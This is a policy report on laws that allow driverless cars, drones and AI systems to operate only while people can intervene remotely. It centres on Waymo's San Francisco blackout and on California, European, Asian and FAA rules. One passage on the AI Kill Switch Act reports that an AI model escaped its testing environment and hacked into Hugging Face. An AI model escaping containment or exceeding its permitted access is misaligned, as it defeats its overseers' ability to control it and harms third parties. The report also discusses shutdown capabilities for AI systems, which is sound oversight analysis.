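# Permission to deploy that depends on a working ability to intervene remotely

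## What it means to permit a system only while people can step in

Some laws let a company run an automated machine among the public only as long as people elsewhere can still stop it, redirect it or help it. California sets such a condition for driverless cars, and the US aviation regulator has proposed one for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the means to shut them down, though the developers would not need a permit to run them.

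On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it may cross, and it stays stopped until it gets an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the answer usually comes promptly. At about 5 p.m. that day, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and cars stood at intersections. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), drawing on social media videos, described the stopped cars with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

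Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the utilities regulator's definition of a stop a car cannot end without outside help. Waymo cautions that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it cannot always tell afterwards whether the help was necessary. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars, at least 63 according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. SFCTA also reported that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

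The cars had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, had required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator since its first driverless rules in 2018 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The permit therefore assumed that a remote operator would respond, but for part of one evening the operator responded too slowly.

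### Kinds of remote intervention

Remote intervention is any action by a person elsewhere that stops, redirects, restricts or helps an automated system while it is operating. These actions involve very different amounts of control over the system. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*, a British study of connected and automated vehicles, classifies remote activities partly by the operator's authority or level of control, and the same idea applies to drones and AI models.

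| Kind | What the person at a distance does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Gives information or confirms a choice; the machine still decides how to act | An employee confirms that a car may cross a dark intersection |
| Restrict | Narrows where, how fast or how much the machine may operate | A developer throttles an AI system |
| Redirect | Gives the machine a new goal or destination | A company orders its cars out of an emergency zone |
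| Drive | Controls the machine's movements in real time | A person at a console steers a car out of a blocked lane |
| Stop | Ends the operation | A developer shuts a model down |

For cars, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the final text of its 2026 rules, divides this scale in the middle, between remote assistants and remote drivers. A remote assistant gives a car information or advice, may set it revised goals, and may alert it that it needs to stop, but the car still does the driving. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates from a distance. Waymo's staff acted as remote assistants during the blackout.

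A driverless car receives commands over a wireless data connection, and its onboard software carries them out. A drone flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning that the responsible person cannot see it directly, receives commands over a link that also sends back the drone's status. A hosted AI model runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, so staff intervene on those servers by slowing traffic, cutting off users or ending processes. Cars and drones can therefore lose contact with the people in charge of them, which normally cannot happen to a hosted model. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so others can run copies that the developer cannot stop.

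The scale measures control and is a poor guide to safety. A stop is the strongest command in the table, yet stopping caused trouble in San Francisco, and a drone has to land somewhere before it can safely switch off. Safety depends heavily on the fallback, which is what the system does by itself when it cannot continue or no human responds. For a driverless car, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, which the California DMV defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. That definition does not specify where the car should stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the concept in the industry's standard vocabulary.

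### Three legal forms

A legislator who wants remote intervention to be possible can require it before a company deploys a system, make its absence a ground for revoking permission later, or impose it on companies that never needed permission.

In the first form, regulators grant a permit only after the applicant shows that people can intervene remotely. In its draft deployment rules, California DMV (2025) barred companies from deploying a driverless vehicle on public roads until they had met a set of conditions, and required those offering remote support to follow the rules on remote staff. A proposed US rule for drones, summarized in the Federal Aviation Administration's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, has the same structure. Operators would need approval for the area where they intend to fly, and they would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for a lost connection.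 For higher-risk operations, a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary.

Companies that already have a permit may have to meet conditions to keep it. California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out. If its cars break the closure, the California DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). From November 11, 2026, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The bar stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). The order concerned how the cars drove, and nobody blamed remote staffing,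 but it illustrates how a permit lets the regulator decide when a restriction ends. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo also limited freeway driving in its other markets, but there the company made the decision itself and can presumably reverse it when it likes.

The remaining form is a standing duty, in which an operator needs no prior permission but has a legal obligation enforced by penalties or orders. An example is the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), covered developers would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

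A company that needs a permit can't run its system until it has persuaded the regulator, so a gap in its application delays the launch. Under a standing duty, the company may launch at once. If its off switch doesn't work, the authorities find out when they inspect it or need to use it, and other people may be harmed as a result. But a standing duty can come with inspections, and a permit office can approve applications with little scrutiny, so the legal form only partly determines whether a faulty off switch is caught in time.

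### Why the ability has to last

Approval is based on a company as it was on one date. The company's ability to intervene remotely depends on people, software, machines and outside suppliers, all of which change later. It therefore matters whether a law requires the operator only to have this ability when it is approved, or to retain it afterwards.

The blackout is a good example because the weak point was left over from a smaller operation. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its public account three days after the event, Waymo explained that it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale". By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to California State Assembly figures. A group of assistants can handle these requests with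 little delay when a few dozen cars share it, but a queue forms when several hundred cars in one darkened part of a city ask for confirmation.

Software changes can raise or lower the number of requests for help. After the outage, Waymo built a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. An update that made the cars more hesitant would increase requests, and the company's staffing chart would not show the change. Remote assistance also depends on suppliers. Waymo's own facilities lost power that afternoon, so it had begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m. Smith also raised the possibility that a local power failure could take down wireless communications, which would prevent assistants from reaching any car, but he had not asked Waymo whether it had backup networks.

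The California DMV accepts that oversight must continue after approval. Applicants must describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the safety case as a document that manufacturers must refine throughout the life of the system. Testing permits last two years before renewal, a long time for a fast-growing fleet. Between renewals, the department relies on regular data reports and its power to request information about incidents.

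### Four questions about any such ability

Whether a remote ability is worth anything comes down to four questions, and they apply to a taxi, a drone or a language model alike:

1. Does the ability exist? The equipment, the software and the authority to use them have to be in place.
2. Is someone on duty? This means a trained person who is free to act, since an employee who is busy with another machine is no help.
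3. Does help arrive in time? The limit depends on what the machine is doing while it waits.
4. Does the command have the intended effect? The machine has to do what the person meant, and the danger has to end as a result.

An ability to intervene can pass the first test and fail any of the others. Waymo had a hotline for first responders during the blackout. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one 911 dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the Assembly's paper. Waymo surely had people assigned to the hotline, but nobody was free to take that call during those 53 minutes.

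With the confirmation requests, remote help failed because it was too slow. Assistants were at work and their help generally worked, since most of the cars eventually drove on, but by then some had been blocking intersections for minutes.

A failure of effect would occur if a developer released an open-weight model and was then ordered to shut it down. Staff could switch off the company's own servers within seconds, but copies elsewhere would keep running. Smith speculated that something similar might have happened with the cars, with assistants able to reach them but the cars' software finding none of the recommendations acceptable. Waymo later pointed to the backlog instead.

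An ability to intervene is a nominal capability if it is documented but, when needed, would fail, come too late or have nobody on duty to use it. The label doesn't imply bad faith. Whether it applies depends on circumstances, since the same remote service can work at noon and be nominal by early evening, when several hundred cars need it at once.

The way a regulator counts failures affects which ones it can see. California's DMV now collects reports of vehicle immobilizations, but a driverless car's stop in an active traffic lane counts only if someone must then retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. This definition excludes a car that blocks a lane for ten minutes, gets an answer from remote staff and drives itself away, and it would exclude most of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco.

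### Why regulators ask for it, and the main objection

One reason for this condition is that a driverless car has no driver whom a police officer or firefighter can wave at, shout to, or ask for the keys. In 2024, after San Francisco's public safety officials had raised concerns, California's legislature passed a law that requires a remote human operator to be able to immobilize a driverless car and requires companies to keep an emergency telephone line.

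Another reason is that no test before approval can cover everything a machine will encounter. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite an unexpected incident in which an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped its testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some supporters also expect remote control to speed up deployment. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backs the bill, compares this control to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He expects developers who can shut their systems down to release them sooner and into riskier markets.

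That last argument is close to the main objection, which is that the promise of remote intervention may reassure the public without protecting it. If regulators accept a less capable machine because people can step in, the public is worse off whenever those people are unavailable. Staff also tend to be overwhelmed when many machines need help at once. Smith has seen inadequate systems across the industry for sorting and assigning requests that exceed the staff's capacity, and he warns that delays can grow well beyond what the shortage alone would cause.

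Smith also questions what sort of machine the permit covers. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation in levels. At level 3 a human must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system handles its own failures. Smith thinks a car arguably belongs at level 3, even if people call it driverless, when it merely pauses in an active lane until a remote assistant replies, in a way that a human driver would not.

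The San Francisco evidence supports the objection only in part. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and remote help seems to work well enough in ordinary conditions. It failed under a surge, a foreseeable event that a regulator could require companies to prepare for. The regulator would first need to know how many people support how many machines. SFCTA reports that Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to vehicles when the city's supervisors asked for it in March 2026. The DMV had been learning about stranded cars from social media and the news.

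## What driverless vehicle permits require of remote staff

The rules that California adopted on April 28, 2026 detail who may work as remote staff, what they must be able to make a car do, and how quickly they must answer calls from police officers and firefighters. The rules do not specify how many cars one remote employee may look after, which is the figure that San Francisco's supervisors had asked Waymo for. Germany, the UK, Japan and China also attach conditions to remote staff, and some of these are stricter on the points that California leaves to the company.

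### Three permits in California

A company reaches driverless commercial service in three steps. It tests with a driver in the seat who can take over at once, then tests with the seat empty, and then deploys, meaning it operates outside any testing program. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a driver before a company may apply to test without one. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles without a driver before driverless deployment. Vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more need 500,000 miles at each step, though up to 400,000 of them may come from outside California. The DMV based the figure for lighter vehicles on data from companies it had already approved, and says it will not rely on mileage alone.

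Permits first require remote staff at the second step. The miles with a driver on board are therefore weak evidence about remote help, because the driver can handle whatever the car cannot. The driverless miles are stronger evidence, but 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish them in ten days, probably without encountering a citywide power cut.

Testing permits have to be renewed, but a deployment permit stays valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The company therefore faces no renewal at which it must show again that its remote service works. It needs new approval for new areas, road types, operating hours or vehicle models, or for a top speed more than 15 mph higher. Adding cars of an approved model is not on that list, so a company could add more cars than its remote service can handle, as Waymo outgrew its confirmation procedure, without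 going back to the department.

### Who counts as a driver

The law treats anyone who performs part of the "dynamic driving task" in real time as a remote driver. The task covers what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning maneuvers, and signaling. It excludes strategic functions such as choosing a destination or a waypoint. Someone who only sends the car a new waypoint or tells it that a lane is clear is a remote assistant.

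The definitions follow J3016, SAE's standard vocabulary for driving automation. The California DMV's original wording departed from J3016, and the department rewrote both definitions to match it after companies objected. This helps a company's engineers and its regulator use the same terms with the same meanings. But SAE presents its levels of automation as technical categories, not legal ones, and in California its vocabulary now determines who needs a permit.

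In practice, the jobs of remote driver and remote assistant overlap. Both must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and hold it there, so an assistant can order a stop as well as give advice. This can still fit the definitions because the software does the braking, even though the assistant's order is what stops the car in traffic.

A further clause lists other abilities: immobilizing the car, following first responders' instructions, letting an emergency official move the car if it has an override system, or making it move as the official directs. The clause joins these items with "or", so it is somewhat unclear whether a company must provide all of them. On the most lenient reading, it would be enough for staff to be able to stop a car but not get it out of the way, which would be a poor result for a city whose main complaint is stationary cars.

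### Licenses and training

A remote driver needs an individual permit from the department. Applicants must have held a driver's license for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years disqualifies them. Remote drivers of heavy trucks are also subject to the same working-hour limits and drug and alcohol testing as other truck drivers.

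A remote assistant needs a valid driver's license but no individual permit. The California DMV's announcement mentions permitting requirements for "remote drivers and assistants", but the adopted text requires permits only for remote drivers. The section on assistants does not specify which state or country must issue the license, or where the assistant must work, and the company only has to record the jurisdiction.

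Training requirements are much the same for remote drivers and remote assistants. Each person completes basic training and an assessment, then qualifies separately for each type of task or request. The company must keep a current list of who is qualified for what, and may assign people only work they are qualified to do. Companies must also describe how they assess and reduce the risk of fatigue among remote drivers. The section on assistants has no such requirement, which seems hard to justify, since a tired assistant can misread a camera image as easily as a tired driver can.

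Once a company has deployed, it must tell the department within ten business days of "any changes to remote assistants or remote drivers". Read literally, that covers every new hire. The department may not have meant it that way, since it had given staff turnover as one of its reasons for not requiring assistants to hold permits.

### The command link

Every driverless car must have a data connection to remote staff, called a command link. The company certifies that the car can use the link to seek and receive help, and that a redundant network lets staff monitor both the car and the link continuously. Passengers must be able to talk to remote staff if something goes wrong. The company also describes what happens if the link weakens or fails, and who does what after a car has reached a minimal risk condition. It must send photographs of the equipment its staff use, such as screens, joysticks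 and keyboards.

The rules set no maximum delay for the link, but the company reports its average and maximum delays in its safety case and explains how it tested that its operations can handle them. A single limit would have been hard to choose, because half a second matters a great deal to someone steering remotely but hardly at all to someone confirming that a road is open. Without a limit, the department has to judge each company's figures individually.

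### Thirty seconds and two minutes

The rules are most specific about how quickly remote staff must respond to emergency officials. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*, these provisions took effect on July 1, 2026. A company must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads, and staff must answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a voice device that connects a nearby official to remote staff equally fast. Truck companies must include a telephone line with the same limit in the plans they write for first responders.

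The rule addresses long holds like the one a 911 dispatcher faced during the blackout, but it limits only the wait for an answer, not the wait for the car to move. Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, a term the rules' definitions omit, and must belong to the company's remote operations support, which includes customer support and dispatching as well as assistants and drivers. A company could presumably have one employee answer and then pass the call to another who can move the car, and the rules do not limit how long the handover may take.

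SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, described a scene where even quick answers from remote staff would not have helped much. Firefighters responding to an overturned vehicle found several driverless cars stopped nearby, as many as five or six in places where any movement could have caused further injuries. The crew could not quickly tell from outside whether each car would stay put, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients. The agency told the department that posting someone at every car to contact remote staff would be an unreasonable burden.

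An area order suits that situation better because it covers the whole fleet at once. Dispatchers, firefighters and police officers can send one to the company by any common means of communication, and they decide how long it lasts. The order can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates.

The California DMV says an area order creates a zone that cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but the rules set no deadline for the last car to leave. A deadline would be hard to set, since a car boxed in by fire engines can't leave on command. An official who wants to use area orders has to notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a town that has made no arrangements may be unable to use them in its first emergency.

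All these time limits start when a person calls or sends a message. There is no deadline for answering a car's own request for help, such as those that piled up in San Francisco. The company describes its response times in its safety case, but it could take ten minutes to answer a waiting car and still comply with the 30-second rule.

### Why there is no staffing ratio

California does not require a particular number of remote assistants or a ratio of assistants to vehicles. A company must describe how it assigns requests for help and how it works out the number of assistants needed at a given time. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that an earlier draft would have required companies to assess a maximum number of vehicles for their remote staff and describe it to the department. Companies would still have chosen the number, but the department could have compared it with the fleet on the road.

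According to the final statement of reasons, California DMV dropped a related proposal for companies to report the response times, locations and numbers of the people who retrieve stranded cars. Commenters had argued that this information changes with operational needs and conditions, and the department noted that it can still ask about specific safety-critical events.

The commenters have a point, because a company needs more staff on a Saturday night than on a Tuesday morning. But a rule can set a response time instead of a headcount. It could require a company to answer, for example, 95% of its cars' requests within a set time, and let the company decide how many people to hire. The rules for the emergency line already do this by requiring an answer within 30 seconds and leaving the staffing to the company. The department's reason for dropping the retrieval figures therefore does little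 to justify having no service standard for waiting cars.

SFMTA also suggested that companies submit an emergency operations plan describing how remote staff would be expected to perform in a natural disaster, power outage or communications outage. The adopted sections on remote drivers and assistants do not require one.

If a company's remote service falls short, its permit remains unchanged unless the department restricts, suspends or revokes it. The department normally gives 30 days' notice before taking any of these steps against a deployment permit, and 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a testing permit, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard.

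### Germany's technical supervisor

Sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, allow a car to drive itself in an approved area if a technical supervisor can remotely deactivate it and approve maneuvers for it. The supervisor must be a natural person but does not have to watch the car continuously.

The Act also requires a car that cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule to put itself into a minimal risk condition, propose a maneuver and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to approve the maneuver. The car must not carry out any maneuver ordered by the supervisor that would endanger people. The supervisor must deactivate the driving function as soon as the car signals the need, and must contact any passengers without delay once the car has stopped in a minimal risk condition.

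California would class this as remote assistance, since the supervisor never steers. Germany nevertheless set much stricter requirements for the job. The ordinance under the Act, as first issued in 2022, required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, along with training and a driver's license. A separate ordinance covers remote driving and took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial period.

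Neither the Act nor the 2022 ordinance sets the number of cars per supervisor or a time in seconds for the duties to act "without delay". But the Act does require a car that loses its connection to the supervisor to enter a minimal risk condition on its own. The federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle and a state-level authority approves the area, and each can withdraw its approval.

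### The UK's licensed operator

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows some vehicles to travel with no user in charge, meaning that nobody on board has to be ready to drive. A company licensed as an operator must oversee these journeys and has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. To get a license, it must be of good repute, in good financial standing, and capable of doing the job. Using such a vehicle on the road with neither a driver nor licensed oversight is a criminal offense.

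This duty is broader than anything in California's rules. An operator that answered every emergency call within 30 seconds but left its cars stopped in intersections would have trouble arguing that it had responded to problems. The duty is also vaguer, because the Act leaves the detailed license requirements to regulations. The government issued a call for evidence on the wider regulatory framework in December 2025 and planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services, with pilots planned from spring 2026. Until the licensing regulations are in force, nobody can say how many staff an operator will need or how fast those staff will have to react.

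### Japan and China

Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has required a permit for "specified automated operation", which is essentially driverless service at level 4. The public safety commission of the prefecture grants the permit. The permit holder must place a supervisor either in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment is working and, if it is not, immediately take steps to end the vehicle's automated operation. The company must also be able to send someone to the scene of a crash. The law does not require the supervisor to hold a driver's license.

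The commission can suspend a permit for up to six months or revoke it, and a local police chief can suspend it provisionally for up to 30 days. While a vehicle is driving, the supervisor's duty to end the operation matters more, because it applies as soon as the equipment fails, even if no official knows about the failure.

In China, Shenzhen's 2022 regulation on intelligent connected vehicles allows fully automated cars to run without a driver, but only in areas and on roads that the city's traffic police have designated. In December 2023, the Ministry of Transport issued national trial guidelines on automated vehicles in transport services. These let fully automated taxis rely on remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. This is the only staffing ratio among the rules compared here. It is easy to check and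 rules out the lowest staffing levels, but a company that meets it could still have every officer busy when another car needs help. The ratio also doesn't change with how much help the cars need.

### European and UN vehicle approval

EU Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated driving systems for fully automated vehicles, so it applies to the product and its manufacturer. It recognizes a "remote intervention operator", a person outside the vehicle who may carry out tasks that an operator on board could do. This person may not drive the vehicle, and the automated system must keep performing the driving task throughout. The role exists only where the manufacturer's safety concept relies on it, and the regulation sets no staffing ratio. Member states keep the right to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, so Germany can still require a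 technical supervisor.

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, adopted in June 2026, likewise concerns the approval of vehicles. It requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, present a safety case and monitor its systems in service. A manufacturer that relies on remote help to keep its vehicles safe would have to justify this in the safety case. This approval does not license control room staff, so a country that wants a named supervisor or a minimum number of staff has to require this in its own law.

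| Rules | Who must be available | What they must be able to do | Numbers for time or staffing | If the condition lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2026 rules | Trained remote staff; remote drivers need individual permits | Stop the car and hold it there; answer emergency officials; direct the fleet out of an area | 30 seconds to answer officials; 2 minutes to issue an area order to the fleet; no ratio | The department may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit |
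| Germany, Road Traffic Act | A technical supervisor | Approve maneuvers; deactivate the car; contact passengers | None | The car stops itself if the link breaks; authorities may withdraw approval |
| UK, 2024 Act | A licensed operator | Detect problems during a journey and respond | None in the Act | Running the vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight is an offense |
| Japan, Road Traffic Act | A supervisor on board or at a monitoring post | Monitor the equipment; end the operation; respond to a crash | None for staffing | The supervisor must end the operation if the monitoring equipment fails; the commission may suspend or revoke the permit |
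| Shenzhen, with China's national guidelines | Remote safety officers for fully automated taxis with nobody on board | Oversee the taxis and step in | At least 1 officer per 3 taxis | Depends on the city's permission |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A remote intervention operator, if the safety concept relies on one | Support the vehicle without driving it | None for staffing | The manufacturer risks its vehicle approval |

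The last column matters most when something goes wrong quickly. Germany requires the car to react to a lost link, and Japan requires the supervisor to react to failed monitoring equipment. California requires a company to describe how its cars respond when the link fails but does not prescribe the response. None of the three has a comparable rule for a control room that is connected and staffed but overwhelmed, as Waymo's was.

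### Whether assistants should be regulated as drivers

The April 2025 proposal would have required a permit for every remote assistant as well as every remote driver. Companies objected that individual permits are meant to let the California DMV monitor a person's driving record, and that assistants perform neither the driving task nor the fallback. The DMV agreed, adding that assistants may join and leave a company often, so individual permits would burden the industry unnecessarily. The companies could also have argued on safety grounds that requiring a permit for each assistant would slow hiring and might leave a growing fleet short of help.

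San Francisco had taken the other side. SFMTA supported individual permits for both roles and wanted the people in them to be available to police officers investigating a crash. If a car moves off after an assistant's answer and hits someone, investigators will want to know who answered, what that person could see and what question the car had sent, whether or not the law calls the assistant a driver.

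Assistants can also cause harm without driving the car. Suppose a car stops at a dark traffic signal and requests confirmation that it may cross, and an assistant wrongly gives it. The software may still detect an approaching truck and brake, but the human check it requested has failed. Bryant Walker Smith's doubt about whether a car that has to wait for such answers is really at level 4 is relevant here, because the assistants' advisory role matters less as a car depends more on them to get through ordinary traffic.

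The companies are right about driving records, since a two-year-old speeding ticket is poor evidence of how well someone reads a camera image. But their argument does not show that assistants need only light regulation. Air traffic controllers do not fly the aircraft either, and aviation authorities still set strict requirements for their training, fitness and working hours. Germany similarly requires its supervisors to have a technical qualification, although they never steer.

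California already has part of such a system. Companies must train assistants for each type of request and keep records of who is qualified for which. The section on assistants leaves gaps in working conditions, because it does not limit how long a shift lasts or how many cars may be waiting for the same person.

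## What drone rules require for flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107, the US rules under which most small commercial drones have flown since 2016, holds a remote pilot in command responsible for each flight. That pilot must be able to direct the drone and normally has to keep it in sight. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed separate rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Part 108 would make the company responsible instead and would stop its staff from flying by hand. The person on duty would work more like a remote assistant in California than like a pilot.

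### Waivers, exemptions and a named pilot

Flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight under Part 107 requires a waiver, which the FAA grants if it is satisfied that the flight can be safe under the waiver's conditions. Part 107 also bars anyone from acting as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time, according to CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*. The FAA can waive that limit too. Audronis and Abramovitz, who work for a drone software company, write that new technology and the industry's needs are putting pressure on that limit.

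Responsibility falls on an individual even when that person flies for a company. DroneLife notes that companies had trouble getting waivers for all their operations because each waiver had to be in one person's name. This helps investigators, since it is clear who should have intervened, but it works poorly for large companies. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes a pipeline operator managing 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections running.

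The FAA does not waive the line-of-sight rule for drones that carry other people's goods for pay, so delivery companies have instead become air carriers under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines, and obtained exemptions from provisions that assume a crew on board. The FAA certified the first of them, Alphabet's Wing, in April 2019. A Wing pilot could operate up to five drones at once, only during the day, and the drones could not hover over people or carry hazardous materials. FAA exemptions for drones typically require the pilot to abort a flight if something unforeseen could endanger people or property.

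Because nobody can fly five aircraft by hand at once, Wing's pilots already worked largely as supervisors who could end a flight, although the law still called them pilots. The FAA set the limit of five as a condition of Wing's approval alone, so it could fit the limit to the aircraft and procedures it had examined, and it later allowed Wing's pilots to oversee many more. But this approach requires every company to negotiate its own terms. In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the drone industry's association, AUVSI, calls the whole system a patchwork that has limited growth.

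### Permits and certificates under Part 108

Part 108 is not yet law. Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026, 16 months after the proposal was published on August 7, 2025, to issue a final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations received the final rule on July 10, 2026 and was still reviewing it on December 3. The details below come from the proposal, and some may change. The FAA has significantly changed earlier drone proposals after public comments, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025).

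A company would apply for a permit if its operations were small and fairly low in risk, or for a certificate if it used larger or faster drones, a bigger fleet, or routes over more people. The FAA says it could issue permits promptly, but would review certificate applicants thoroughly and supervise them more closely afterwards. Certificate holders would also need a training program and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks.

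Each permit would cover one type of operation and limit the size of the fleet. According to Pilot Institute, the cap would be 100 drones for package delivery, 25 for aerial surveying and 10 for agriculture. Permits would last 24 months. Both limits would give the FAA chances to review a company again, and California's deployment permits have neither. A delivery company with 100 drones would have to apply for a certificate before buying more, and the FAA could then ask whether its remote staff had kept up with its fleet. But certificates often have no fleet cap, so the largest operators would not face this check.

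The FAA would consider how many people are nearby when it approves a flying area, and would add conditions as that number rises. From category 2 upward, an operator would also have to meet the conditions of all lower categories.

| Category | People nearby | Main condition added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No group of 10 or more within a mile | Keep 50 feet from people who are not taking part |
| 2 | A group of 10 or more within a mile | No radio links that rely on the rules for unlicensed devices |
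| 3 | A group of 25 or more within a mile | Coordinate flight plans with other drones by an approved method |
| 4 | A group of 100 or more within half a mile | Hold an operating certificate |
| 5 | A group of 2,500 or more within half a mile | Detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position |

The condition for category 2 matters for remote intervention because Wi-Fi routers and many other household devices share the unlicensed radio bands, so a command link on those bands is more likely to suffer interference where more people live. California's rules for driverless cars do not tie the type of radio to the number of people around the car. The FAA would leave much of the detail on coverage and lost links to the operator and the manufacturer.

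### The supervisor and the coordinator

Every company would need an operations supervisor, whom the FAA describes as "directly responsible for and the final authority" on the safe operation of all its drones. Part 107 uses nearly the same words for the remote pilot. But a remote pilot is responsible for one drone, while the supervisor would be responsible for a whole fleet and would not normally direct any of the flights. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, describes this as a shift of responsibility from the individual pilot to the organization. That would make it harder for a company to blame an accident on one pilot's mistake. But the person with final authority may be busy with other work when a drone gets into trouble.

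The flight coordinator would monitor the flight and would need at least five hours' experience with the same make and model of drone in the previous 12 months, gained under the supervision of someone already qualified. Neither the coordinator nor the supervisor would need a pilot certificate or an FAA medical certificate, but both would have to pass a security check by the Transportation Security Administration.

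Five hours is not much, even for a job with few controls to learn. A trainee could easily complete them in good weather without seeing a drone lose its link, let alone several at once. Companies would also have to train coordinators, and that training would have to cover what the five hours leave out.

Unlike California's rules for remote assistants, the proposal limits working hours. Staff could be on duty for at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of continuous rest before each duty period and one day off a week. A 14-hour day is still very long for somebody who mostly watches a screen, so the weekly limit may do more to prevent fatigue than the daily one.

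### Whether anyone has to be watching

Summaries of the proposal differ on whether every flight needs a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists the coordinator as one of two required positions for operators with certificates. NAAA, the association of crop-spraying pilots and businesses, concluded from an early reading that operators with permits would need one as well. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* that companies would designate coordinators "as needed".

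DroneXL's detailed review of the 647-page document gives the most specific answer, which is that a company needs a coordinator only if the manufacturer's operating instructions require one. This fits Crowell & Moring's "as needed" and the rest of the proposal, which relies on the manufacturer's instructions for the number of drones per coordinator. The fact sheet is probably a simplification. If DroneXL is right, a manufacturer could design a drone to fly with nobody monitoring it, and a company could use it that way once the FAA had accepted the design.

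California, Germany and Japan require somebody to be available while a driverless car is on the road. The FAA's approach to drones is more like the EU's vehicle approval rules, which expect a remote operator only where the manufacturer's safety concept relies on one.

There is a reasonable argument for this. If a drone can handle every foreseeable problem by itself, a coordinator would have nothing to do and would be a safeguard in name only, and the company might cite the coordinator's presence as a reason to trust a poorly tested aircraft. It is better to make the manufacturer prove that the drone can manage alone. But a coordinator might catch a problem that nobody foresaw, for example by noticing that three drones have landed in the same street for no obvious reason and grounding the rest. Each drone would judge only its own situation, and the operations supervisor, who could also ground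 the fleet, might not be watching.

Some drone experts have found the proposal inconsistent about when it allows one supervisor to oversee a fleet of highly automated drones. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports this inconsistency in a comparison of the proposal with beyond-visual-line-of-sight (BVLOS) operations the FAA had already approved.

### Drones per coordinator

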